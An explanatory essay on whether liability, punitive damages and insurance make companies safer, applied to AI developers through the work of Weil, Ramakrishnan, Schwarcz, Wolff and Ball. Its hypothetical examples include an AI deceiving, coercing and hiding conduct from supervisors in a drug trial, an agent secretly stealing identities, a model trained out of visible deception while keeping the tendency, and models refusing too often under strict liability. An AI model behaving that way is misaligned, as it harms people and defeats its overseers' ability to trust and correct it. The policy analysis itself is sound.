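# Do Liability and Fines Make Companies Safer? The Evidence and What It Means for AI Developers

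## How liability and fines are meant to change a company's choices

When a company leaks people's data, pollutes their water or sells them something that injures them, the law can make it pay. Lawmakers usually hope that this will prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because a company that expects to pay for accidents should spend more on safety before anything goes wrong. Many proposals for governing artificial intelligence assume that companies will respond this way. Decades of experience with liability and fines in other industries can test that assumption, but only once it is clear how these measures should work and where they can fail.

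### The legal terms

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. The person harmed usually enforces it by suing for payment, called damages. Under a negligence rule, a company owes damages only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it owes them however careful it was. Negligence is the normal rule, and American courts keep strict liability mainly for abnormally dangerous activities. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) lists keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas as examples.

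AI developers already fall under the negligence rule by default. A court judging a developer's care would ask whether the developer broke a safety statute and whether it followed the industry's own standards. Obeying regulations does not normally protect a company from liability by itself, unless a legislature creates a safe harbour, which shields any company that meets a set standard. The law is much less settled on misuse, where a user or a criminal causes harm with the company's product.

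A fine, or civil penalty, is money that a company pays to the state for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed. When victims bring viable claims against a company, the vast majority end in a settlement, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. The company pays an agreed sum and the victim drops the claim. The prospect of paying a settlement can still make a company careful, but a settlement produces no ruling from which other companies could learn what reasonable care requires.

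Reputational loss is the business a company loses when customers and investors learn of the harm. It doesn't require a court order, and in some markets it could be enough to make firms careful. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economic theory, explains that if buyers can see how risky each firm's product is, they pay less for the risky ones, and firms take the right amount of care even without liability. If buyers know only the average risk across the industry, a careful firm cannot charge extra for its care, and without liability no firm in the model takes any. People who never bought the product cannot put this pressure on firms, because they have no purchases to withhold.

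All of these costs, including legal fees, are sanctions. They can compensate victims and deter harm, two purposes that people often confuse. Compensation repairs a victim's loss afterwards, while deterrence leads a company to change its behaviour in advance to avoid the sanction. Deterrence depends on how much the company pays, not on who receives the money. A company would have the same reason to be careful if it had to pay the state, rather than the victims, for all the harm it did. Sanctions can also compensate victims without deterring much, so a large payout is weak evidence that anyone became safer. For example, car accidents make up about half of American injury litigation, but Shavell suspects that much of it deters very little because drivers already fear injury and criminal charges.

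### What the company weighs

In the standard model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x. The yearly chance of an accident, p(x), falls as spending rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident does harm H. Society does best when x + p(x)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. Under strict liability, a company that pays in full for the harm it causes bears this whole sum, so it picks the level of care that is best for society. The court has to measure the harm, but it doesn't have to know how the company could have prevented it. This is a large part of liability's appeal when the company understands its technology far better than any official does.

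Real companies face a smaller bill. With the main obstacles put in, the company minimises

x + q · p(x) · min(sH, A)

where q is the chance that the company has to pay once harm has happened, s is the share of the harm that it must pay for, and A is its assets. The last term is whichever is smaller, the charge or everything the company owns. Multiplying that amount by q gives the expected sanction for an accident. The company goes on adding care until one more dollar of it saves less than a dollar in likely sanctions.

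Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm, and a precaution costing $0.8 million a year would cut its yearly chance from 2% to 1%. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $1 million a year, so it is worth its cost to society. A company that always pays for all the harm would save the same $1 million, so it would buy the precaution. But if the company pays only half the time, and then for only 30% of the harm, an accident costs it $15 million on average. The precaution would then save it only $0.15 million a year, so it would not buy it, even if nobody there was reckless or ill-informed. The precaution saves the company money only if the probability that it pays (q) times the share of the harm it pays for (s) exceeds 0.8. A company that paid for 90% of the harm 85% of the time would still decline, because the product is 0.765.

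Several ordinary problems can keep q low. Victims may not know who harmed them. Someone whose bank password is stolen, for example, may never find out that an AI system helped the thief. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm, so a polluter responsible for 30% of the cancers in a town might never pay for any of them. Suing is also expensive. In Shavell's example, a harm of 100 is certain unless the injurer spends 1 on care, which reduces its chance to 1%. If a lawsuit costs the victim 200, the victim will not sue. The injurer knows this and does not spend the 1, so society loses 100. If the threat of a suit were credible, the injurer would take care, and the total expected cost, including lawsuits, would be 4.

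The share s falls below one when courts leave out losses that are hard to measure, when a statute caps damages, or when nobody can sue over that kind of harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues put election interference in the last group.

If the only problem is that the company sometimes escapes liability, courts can correct for it by charging the company more when it is caught. In the example, dividing the harm by q gives $200 million. Paid half the time, that averages to the full $100 million. This is the main economic argument for punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss in order to punish or deter. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, would ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. On this view, a firm should pay a multiple of the harm if it dumps toxic waste at night, but not if it does the same harm in plain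 sight. Charging too much makes companies overspend on precautions. A company certain to pay $200 million for $100 million of harm would spend up to $2 million a year on a precaution worth $1 million.

Raising the charge to make up for the times a company escapes liability does not work if the company cannot pay. A company with only $100 million loses the same amount whether it is charged $100 million or $200 million. Since it still escapes half the time, the precaution saves it only $0.5 million, which is too little to make it worth buying. Economists call a company that cannot pay for the full harm it causes judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the examples of an injurer with $30,000 who treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, and an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant able to do billions in damage. In his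 model, the poorest injurers take no care under strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticise earlier work for grouping defendants who never reach court with defendants who cannot pay. The example above supports their criticism, because a bigger award helps with the first problem but not the second. Even a rich AI developer could be judgment-proof if the possible disaster is large enough to exceed its worth.

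Those calculations all assume strict liability. Under negligence, a company that buys the precaution has taken reasonable care and owes nothing even if the accident happens anyway. The precaution therefore saves it the entire expected bill, rather than half as under strict liability. For the same company with $100 million in assets, facing the $200 million charge, going without the precaution costs an expected 2% × 0.5 × $100 million, or $1 million a year, so it now spends the $0.8 million. Shavell proves that, in general, limited assets weaken care less under negligence than under strict liability.

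The result holds only if the court knows what reasonable care is, can observe whether the company took it, and charges a careless company for the whole accident. If the company pays only for accidents that proper care would have prevented, the extra incentive in the example disappears.

Negligence has a further weakness, which is that a company can profit from an activity that costs society more than it is worth. In the example, the precaution still leaves $1 million a year of expected harm, which the victims bear under negligence. An activity worth $1.5 million a year to the company therefore looks profitable after $0.8 million of care, although it costs society $1.8 million. Strict liability would stop the activity by making the company pay for the remaining harm. For a technology that remains substantially dangerous after every reasonable precaution, the decision whether to run the business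 at all may matter more than the level of care.

### How much security is worth buying

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out a version of the model for corporate data security, and later work on security spending starts from it. For a firm with a set of data to protect, L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. The vulnerability v is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra on security, and S(z, v) is that chance after the firm spends z. The firm chooses z to maximise [v − S(z, v)]L − z, which is the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends.

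For two families of S, Gordon and Loeb found that the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL, and is often far lower. In one of their cases, a firm that does nothing is certain to lose $400,000. It should spend $100,000, which halves the risk. With the other family of functions and the same potential loss, the firm should spend nothing when vulnerability is below about 10%. It should also spend nothing when vulnerability is above about 70%, because protecting very exposed data costs too much for what it achieves.

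Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, showed that the ceiling holds whenever S is log-convex in spending, which means that the percentage of the remaining risk removed by each further dollar never rises. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits the mathematician Baryshnikov with reaching the same result independently. Independent layers of defence meet this condition because their effects multiply (two measures that each stop half of all attacks together let a quarter through) and a sensible firm buys the best-value measures first. To prove the result, let r be the optimal spending divided by the expected loss that remains at that point. Log-convexity implies that the original expected loss was at least e^r times the remaining one, so spending is at most r/e^r of the original loss, and r/e^r is never larger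 than 1/e.

The 37% rule does not hold for some defences. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson built examples in which a finite budget removes nearly all of the threat and the best level of spending approaches 50% of the expected loss, or almost 100% if one technical condition is dropped. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later exposition of the model, accepts that the rule can fail when its assumptions do. The $0.8 million precaution above is such a case. It costs 40% of a $2 million expected loss and is still worth buying. The rule fails here because the model assumes that a firm can spend a little at a time, and this precaution has to be bought all at once. Willemson also saw no reason to think that either of the original families describes any real threat, so 37% is a poor guide for setting a budget.

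Gordon and Loeb count only the firm's own losses in L. Customers' losses count when a lawsuit, a fine or lost business passes them on to the firm, which raises L and therefore optimal spending. If the firm bears 15% of the harm, as in the example with q at 0.5 and s at 0.3, the ceiling on its optimal spending drops from 37% of society's expected loss to between 5% and 6%. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) also concluded, in general terms, that harm to others can make it rational for a firm to underinvest in security. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because they think it unrealistic that a firm would weigh only averages in such cases.

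Researchers still use the Gordon-Loeb model. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to attacks that come in bursts, and Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, applies one of its formulas to AI. In Tsoy's model, a developer sells competing firms access to a language model, and the firms bear the cost when it gives bad advice or abuses a customer. The developer may invest too little in safety because its fees capture only part of what the safety is worth to those firms. Higher fines for accidents raise investment, but with diminishing returns. In the simplest version, doubling the cost of an accident raises the firms' target level of safety training by about 41%. Fines also cut profits, which could slow adoption. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes perfect enforcement of mandatory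 safety levels.

### How researchers look for an effect

This theory predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. The size is hard to measure because companies differ in ways that confuse simple comparisons. Large firms attract more attackers and also have larger security budgets, so comparing breaches with spending could show almost any relationship between the two.

One common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a law with the change in a similar group that the law did not reach. Suppose identity theft falls by 10% in states that pass a data security law and by 4% in states that do not. The estimated effect is the difference, 6 percentage points. This estimate depends on the assumption that theft would have changed at the same rate in both groups without the law. That assumption fails if states pass such laws when theft is at a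 peak and about to fall anyway. The method can also understate a law's effect if national companies respond to one state's law by improving security everywhere, because that makes the comparison states safer too.

An event study uses share prices to estimate how investors reacted to news about a company. The researcher estimates how the shares would normally have moved that day, usually from the movement of the whole market, and attributes the rest to the news. If the shares of a $10 billion company fall 3% on the day it announces a breach, when the market's movement implied a fall of 1%, the researcher attributes the other 2%, about $200 million, to the breach. In the formula, this figure is evidence only of what investors guess the sanction will be, and it doesn't show whether p(x) fell afterwards. The shares may also have fallen because the breach revealed that the company was badly run,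 or moved earlier because the news had leaked.

Breach counts can mislead because many of the laws under study are breach notification laws, which require companies to tell people when their personal data has been exposed. These laws can change how many breaches are disclosed as well as how many occur. Suppose there are 100 breaches a year, and companies disclose 40 of them. After a notification law takes effect, better security reduces the total to 80, but companies now disclose 90% of them. The public count rises from 40 to 72, so the law appears to have nearly doubled breaches when it actually reduced them by a fifth. Heavy penalties can have the opposite effect, lowering the public count even if breaches don't fall, if companies respond by looking less hard for intrusions or by concealing them.

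Difference-in-differences does not remove this problem, because disclosure changes in the same states and at the same time as security. Researchers need an outcome that does not depend on the company's reporting, such as identity thefts that victims report, or weaknesses that an outsider can detect by scanning the company's systems.

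## The case for making AI developers pay for harm

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the fullest case for using liability as the main tool of AI governance. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) is a reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, who gave liability a supporting role until governments write proper regulations. Weil doesn't think current law is adequate, so he proposes strict liability for harm from advanced AI, compulsory insurance with required coverage that grows with a system's dangerous capabilities, and a new use of punitive damages for disasters too large for any company to pay for.

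### Why the developer should carry the risk

Many people harmed by AI, such as those who lose their savings to a stranger's AI-assisted scam, were never the developer's customers, so they can't pressure it by taking their business elsewhere.

The gap between a developer's own losses and everyone else's is widest when the risk is extreme. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast episode hosted by Daniel Filan (2024), Weil described a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company would take that bet. But if each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected loss is $80 billion, more than the expected gain of $50 billion.

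A government could charge for such risks with a tax, and Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax. Every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car, so it makes sense to charge for emissions rather than for the damage they cause. He thinks AI developers should instead be charged for the harm, because nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model is at release, but a victim will often be able to identify the system that hurt them. A tax on large models would also charge careful and careless developers the same.

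Safety rules have a different problem, because a regulator has to know what works. No one yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, and the people who know most about it tend to work for the developers. A company that has met a rule also has little reason to go further. If it has to pay for harm, it has a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of, or to wait six months for better tools to inspect its model. Weil would still allow some safety rules, as long as obeying them doesn't protect a company from lawsuits.

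Rules also go out of date. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, gives the example of a safety audit required only for models above a certain size, which misses the danger once smaller models can do the same things. A duty to pay for harm doesn't need this kind of updating. Lawmakers can also pass it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is, an advantage that Weil (2025) puts first in *The Case for AI Liability*.

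This last advantage is lost when a developer wrongly believes its system is harmless. The developer expects to pay nothing, so the law doesn't make it any more careful. Weil's answer is the compulsory insurance, because the developer would then also have to convince an insurer that the system is harmless.

### Why Weil prefers strict liability to negligence

Negligence law already covers AI developers, but in *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil thinks courts ask too narrow a question. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting. It doesn't ask whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow in AI cases. Suppose a developer does all the standard safety training and testing, and a criminal then gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run an enormous scam. The developer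 would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

Strict liability would make the developer consider whether the model is worth releasing at all. Product liability, despite its reputation for strictness, does little to encourage this. A victim who claims the design was flawed usually has to show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury, which is hard if nobody has built a safer model.

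Courts could apply strict liability to frontier AI by treating it as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. An activity usually qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks training frontier models is clearly uncommon, given what it costs, and expects the argument to be about the risk. Weil considers this classification a modest step for courts, but thinks they are unlikely to take it by default. Henson (2024) also defends the classification in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*.

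Legislatures could act sooner. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases where an AI system does something wrongful that nobody intended. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the same conduct by a human would be grounds for a lawsuit, and if neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. The victims would not have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take.

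The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a different model bill. It covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and makes their developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Weil criticised Anthropic in 2024 for supporting liability only after an actual catastrophe, and part of that criticism applies to this bill. If a $50 billion disaster would bankrupt a company, the bill gives it no extra reason to prevent a $500 billion one.

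The most detailed defence of negligence is Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ramakrishnan, also one of van der Merwe's co-authors, argues against Weil that negligence courts can question the decision to release a model. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court accepted that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could likewise decide that a developer should not have released a model. This weakens Weil's claim, though a drug that nobody should take is an easier case than a model that helps millions of people and carries a small chance of disaster.

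Ramakrishnan also worries that developers would stop offering useful things. Suppose a developer is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Under strict liability, it pays whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, but it collects only a fraction of the benefit to everyone else, so it will probably make the model refuse too often. Weil would keep the liability and reward the benefits separately, with grants, tax credits or prizes. As Ramakrishnan points out, a general subsidy doesn't make the answer about doses any less risky for the company. The government would have to subsidise particular answers in particular circumstances, which is hardly practical. Ramakrishnan's argument seems right for everyday uses of AI, but it is a weaker objection to strict liability for capabilities such as designing a pathogen, where the public would lose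 much less from extra refusals.

Ramakrishnan also applies Shavell's result that strict liability does worse than negligence when companies are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay for all the harm they cause. Imagine a developer worth less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways to release a model. One has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, and the other, more profitable, has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion. Under strict liability the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, and it would then owe nothing. Weil needs to answer this because he most wants to prevent the largest disasters.

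### Charging for disasters that didn't happen

Weil would make the developer pay before a disaster happens, when a smaller accident shows how much worse the harm could have been. He calls these accidents warning shots or near misses. In his main example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The trial causes $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, so ordinary damages come to $10 million.

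Now suppose the court finds that releasing this system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would add $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests sending part of such awards to an AI safety fund instead of the victims. The developer's incentive would not change, because it pays the same amount either way.

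Suppose $500 million of extra testing would cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.1%. The testing would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so it is worth doing. A developer with $10 billion to lose would reduce its own expected losses by only $10 million, because it can't lose more than it has. But if it expects the clinical trial case to reach court, the testing would also cut its punitive damages from $2 billion to $1 billion, so the developer would pay for the testing.

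But this assumes that the near miss is bound to happen. If there is only a 10% chance of one, a $2 billion award costs the developer $200 million on average, and the testing saves it about $100 million, which isn't enough. The award would have to be $20 billion to restore the incentive. That is twice what the developer owns and about twice the largest insurance policy that Weil thinks a company can currently buy.

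Weil acknowledges this problem. He calculates that punitive damages can cover catastrophes up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only up to ten times that loss if there are ten. The example has 50 near misses per catastrophe (a 10% chance of a near miss against a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe), so if the largest insurable loss is $10 billion, the method works for catastrophes of up to $500 billion, half the size of the one in question.

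### What the court would have to estimate

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each victim's punitive damages:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, which is $2 billion in the example. CP is this victim's ordinary damages, and CT is the total ordinary damages expected from the developer's conduct. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the injury is connected to the risk of catastrophe. EP is 1 if precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average EP over all the injuries. People whom the system deceived would receive more than people it hurt through a simple typing error, because deception is a much better sign of greater harm to come.

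Weil treats CT as easy to estimate, because the developer will have withdrawn the system by the time of the trial and the court can add up the harm it did. But the actual harm can differ from the expected harm. If the near miss had a 10% chance of happening and did $10 million of harm, the expected harm is $1 million and the formula gives the $20 billion award. Using the actual harm brings the award back to $2 billion, which leaves the developer with too little incentive. A law based on the formula would have to specify whether CT is the actual or the expected harm.

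N is much harder to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate the chance that the system is capable of each and the chance that it would do it. Adding up the expected harm from each gives a minimum, since the evaluators may have missed something. The estimate should be what a reasonable developer would have estimated before release. The jury can't raise it merely because an accident followed, but can use the accident as evidence of what the developer knew or should have known.

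The harm in N also needs a monetary value. In almost every American state, when someone is killed, neither the estate nor the family can claim damages for the value of the victim's life to the victim. Weil notes that this rule, taken literally, would set the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. He doesn't expect a court to go that far, but he wants legislatures to change the rule.

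### Objections to the near-miss proposal

Current law is the most obvious obstacle. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. Courts are also reluctant to award punitive damages many times larger than ordinary damages, and in Weil's example they are 200 times as large. There is no precedent for basing an award on harm that never occurred.

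Weil replies that the economic reason for punitive damages has nothing to do with malice. But the courts didn't follow Polinsky and Shavell's version of that argument, so he is counting on legislatures. A statute would at least warn companies in advance, which might ease some of the constitutional concern about very large awards. He admits that legislatures almost always limit liability when they reform this area of law. But he hopes that once politicians are seriously discussing bans on training large models, making companies pay for harm will look moderate.

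The other common objection is that no jury could estimate the risk of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury makes it later than a regulator would, after seeing how the system failed. This answer is only partly convincing, because a regulator who requires a cheap precaution needs to know only that the risk is big enough to justify it, while a jury needs an actual figure. The award would be 100 times larger if the jury put the chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000 rather than one in 100,000.

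Weil isn't very worried about such errors as long as juries don't consistently award too much or too little, because companies respond to the award they expect on average. Limited assets weaken this argument slightly. Bankruptcy caps what a company pays when an award is far too high, but nothing makes up for awards that are far too low, so even unbiased errors reduce what a company expects to pay.

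### What liability would leave undone

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) first concedes that companies facing liability would still spend too little on safety research. Once someone publishes a better way to make AI safe, everyone can use it, including competitors who paid nothing. Suppose a $50 million project would reduce the expected liability of ten developers by $10 million each. Together they would save $100 million, but none would fund the project alone. Economists call this a public good problem, and Weil would address it with prizes, subsidies and philanthropy.

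A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would instead make AI companies share responsibility for each other's catastrophes. A company would then have a reason to give its rivals any safety tool it had already built. But the company would still get only part of the benefit of new research it paid for, unless the companies agreed to fund that research together.

Weil agrees with van der Merwe and colleagues that nobody could sue over election interference, and he adds some indirect harms that liability would also miss. For example, a company might publish a powerful model that frightens its rivals into releasing their own too early. If one of those rushed models hurts someone, the company that started the rush would owe nothing. Developers might also move to countries with weaker laws, and governments that build or take over AI systems are unlikely to worry much about damages.

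A developer might learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. For example, it could train a model out of small, detectable deceptions but leave the dangerous tendency behind them untouched. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, agreed with a commenter that this could happen. The EP term in his formula is partly meant to prevent it, but without near misses, there is no case in which to apply the formula.

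### The facts the case depends on

Weil deduces most of his argument from the economic model, so it depends on the model's assumptions being true of real companies. The most important assumption is that companies take more care when they expect to pay more for harm. Studies of data security, pollution, medicine and workplaces can test this. The expected payments must also be large compared with what a developer earns by moving quickly. That requires victims to trace their injuries to a particular system, often one that a criminal was using.

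Developers must also be able to find precautions that work, or extra spending will do little to improve safety. If developers underestimate the danger, insurers have to judge it more accurately.

The near-miss proposal works only if small accidents are much more common than catastrophes and have the same causes. Past industries offer little guidance on that, and Weil told Filan that he doesn't know how likely the different kinds of AI accident are.

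## The case that liability does little for safety

Several US senators from both parties want AI companies to be liable when people misuse their models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports their argument that this would give the companies more incentive to prevent cyberattacks and other harms. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Dean Ball all doubt that the threat of lawsuits makes companies much more careful. Schwarcz and Wolff base their doubts on the history of cyber insurance, while Ball bases his on American courts.

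### The precedent of cyber insurance

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) is by Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, and Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Tufts. It starts from the fact that companies insure themselves against lawsuits. If an insurer pays the damages, the threat of a lawsuit does little to make a company careful unless the insurer charges careful companies less.

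Take again the precaution that costs $0.8 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 2% to 1%. Suppose the company is liable for all the harm and fully insured against it. If the premium matches the company's expected loss, the precaution lowers the premium from $2 million to $1 million, so the company buys the precaution. If the insurer instead charges every company of that size $2 million, the precaution saves the company nothing. Even if the company had to pay the first $10 million of any loss itself, the precaution would save it only $0.1 million a year, less than the $0.8 million it costs.

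Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to charge close to a flat rate, because cyber insurers did. In 2002 California passed the first American breach notification law. People who learned that their data had leaked could sue, and insurers began selling cover for the legal bills. By 2012 the Department of Homeland Security hoped insurers would do much of a regulator's work. The hope was that they would learn from claims which safeguards worked, offer discounts for them and revise the terms every year, much as fire insurers had encouraged people to install sprinklers. The market grew, but most insurers still set premiums by a company's revenue and industry.

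### Why AI could be harder to insure

The cyber insurers' first problem was a lack of data. Companies had to report leaks of personal data but few other kinds of attack, so they didn't disclose most of the others. The insurers' records also went out of date quickly because attackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware (attacks that lock a company's files until it pays) surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

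Companies don't have to report many AI incidents, and some would be impossible to recognise. If a criminal uses a chatbot to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it, neither the victim nor the insurer may ever learn that AI was involved. AI systems also change so quickly that last year's accidents may be a poor guide to next year's, even when nobody is attacking the systems.

Insurers also struggled to tell careful clients from careless ones. They relied on questionnaires, and a company could honestly answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second check after the password) even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. An insurer that insisted on an inspection risked losing the client to a competitor that didn't. Most insurers lack the technical expertise to inspect an AI system, and they would face the same competition for clients.

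Even a thorough inspector needs to know which safety measures work. Cyber insurers often required encryption and firewalls without good evidence of which measures prevented the most harm, partly because the lawyers handling a breach sometimes preferred not to have the details recorded. There is even less agreement about which measures make AI safer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the agreement hardly extends beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency and testing.

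The last problem is that one failure can hit many of an insurer's clients at once. An insurer can spread its hurricane risk by selling policies in other regions, but a flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud service could hurt clients in every country and industry. Many cyber insurers therefore exclude certain catastrophes and limit how much cover they sell. AI poses the same problem, because most AI products depend on models from a few companies.

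Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers would help AI companies reduce their liability without making their systems much safer. An insurer might bring in lawyers early, or require safeguards that look good in court but do little. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence law for AI, writes on The ALI Adviser that liability has basic defects that no change in legal doctrine would adequately fix.

Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars. Crashes are hard to hide, and with enough of them an insurer can estimate the risk reasonably well. For years, a few insurers have also sold guarantees that a narrow AI product will perform as promised. Schwarcz and Wolff are pessimistic about chatbots and about agents, which act on a user's behalf. A chatbot might fail to alert anyone about a suicidal user, for example, or an agent might send money to the wrong account.

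They would start with mandatory reporting for those systems. They praise California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large AI companies report their risks and safeguards but limits the penalty to $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. Congress did not require wider reporting of cyberattacks until 2022, and they think it lost 20 years by waiting for insurers to collect the data. They admit that regulators don't know which AI safeguards work either, but reports would help regulators find out.

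Reporting and liability can also work together. California's 2002 reporting law led to lawsuits because people learned that companies had lost their data. Wolff was somewhat more hopeful about insurance in Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), writing that cyber insurers' advice had improved as they gained more data, and that disclosure rules could help insurers price and manage more kinds of AI risk.

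### How well the insurance argument holds up

Schwarcz and Wolff assume that AI companies can pass their liability on to insurers, but the largest developers have struggled to do so. OpenAI could not buy as much cover for emerging AI risks as it might need, and Anthropic is reportedly paying part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Many smaller businesses may also lose cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies.

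A company without insurance pays for the harm it causes, up to the value of everything it owns, so liability gives it a direct reason to be careful. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that some companies may ignore catastrophic risks they can't insure. That may be true, but it is a claim about how managers think, and the history of insurers' pricing does little to test it.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because cyber insurance also started small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that the cyber insurance market grew, but argue that it did little to make clients more secure.

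*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) offers a better reply. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, writes that cyber insurers now continuously scan clients' systems for weaknesses and agree on requiring certain safeguards, including multi-factor authentication. A crude premium still rises as a company does more business, so it can discourage a risky activity even if it doesn't reward care. But a premium based on revenue would do little to restrain a developer that earns little from a very dangerous model.

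Supporters of liability can also argue that data breach lawsuits were never expensive enough to test whether liability works. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 estimate that breached companies spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs. At that average, a company with a one-in-ten chance of a breach each year would save about $107,000 a year in legal costs by preventing every breach. That is too little to persuade a large company to rebuild its network, whether or not it has insurance.

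### Ball's objections to relying on the courts

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025), an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, technology policy researcher Dean Ball argues that America has already tried using liability to make companies compete on safety. In the mid-twentieth century, judges and legal scholars made it much easier to sue manufacturers, expecting them to make safer products as a result. Ball calls the outcome a failure. Insurance became so expensive that towns removed diving boards from swimming pools, and vaccine makers left the American market.

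#### Judges and juries

Ball's main example of a bad verdict is the case of Dewayne Johnson, a California school groundskeeper who was drenched in the weedkiller Roundup and later diagnosed with lymphoma. A jury awarded him $289 million, reduced to $21 million on appeal, even though the Environmental Protection Agency had rated the weedkiller an unlikely cause of cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified Roundup's main ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015, although Ball says the organization agreed with the EPA. The jury was choosing between experts who disagreed, so the case is weaker evidence of jury incompetence than Ball suggests.

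Inaccurate verdicts would make liability less effective, because a company has less reason to take care if care doesn't protect it in court. Suppose the company with the $0.8 million precaution has no insurance and is always sued under a negligence rule. If juries always judge its care correctly, the precaution saves it $2 million a year. If every verdict is a coin toss, the company expects to pay $1 million a year without the precaution and $0.5 million with it. The precaution then saves only $0.5 million, which is less than its price, so the company doesn't buy it.

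Plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money, which could do similar damage. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm. Ball also thinks holding a developer liable for its users' crimes makes no more sense than suing a phone company for a fraud committed by telephone. Ball would protect developers from such suits if they meet a private certifier's standards.

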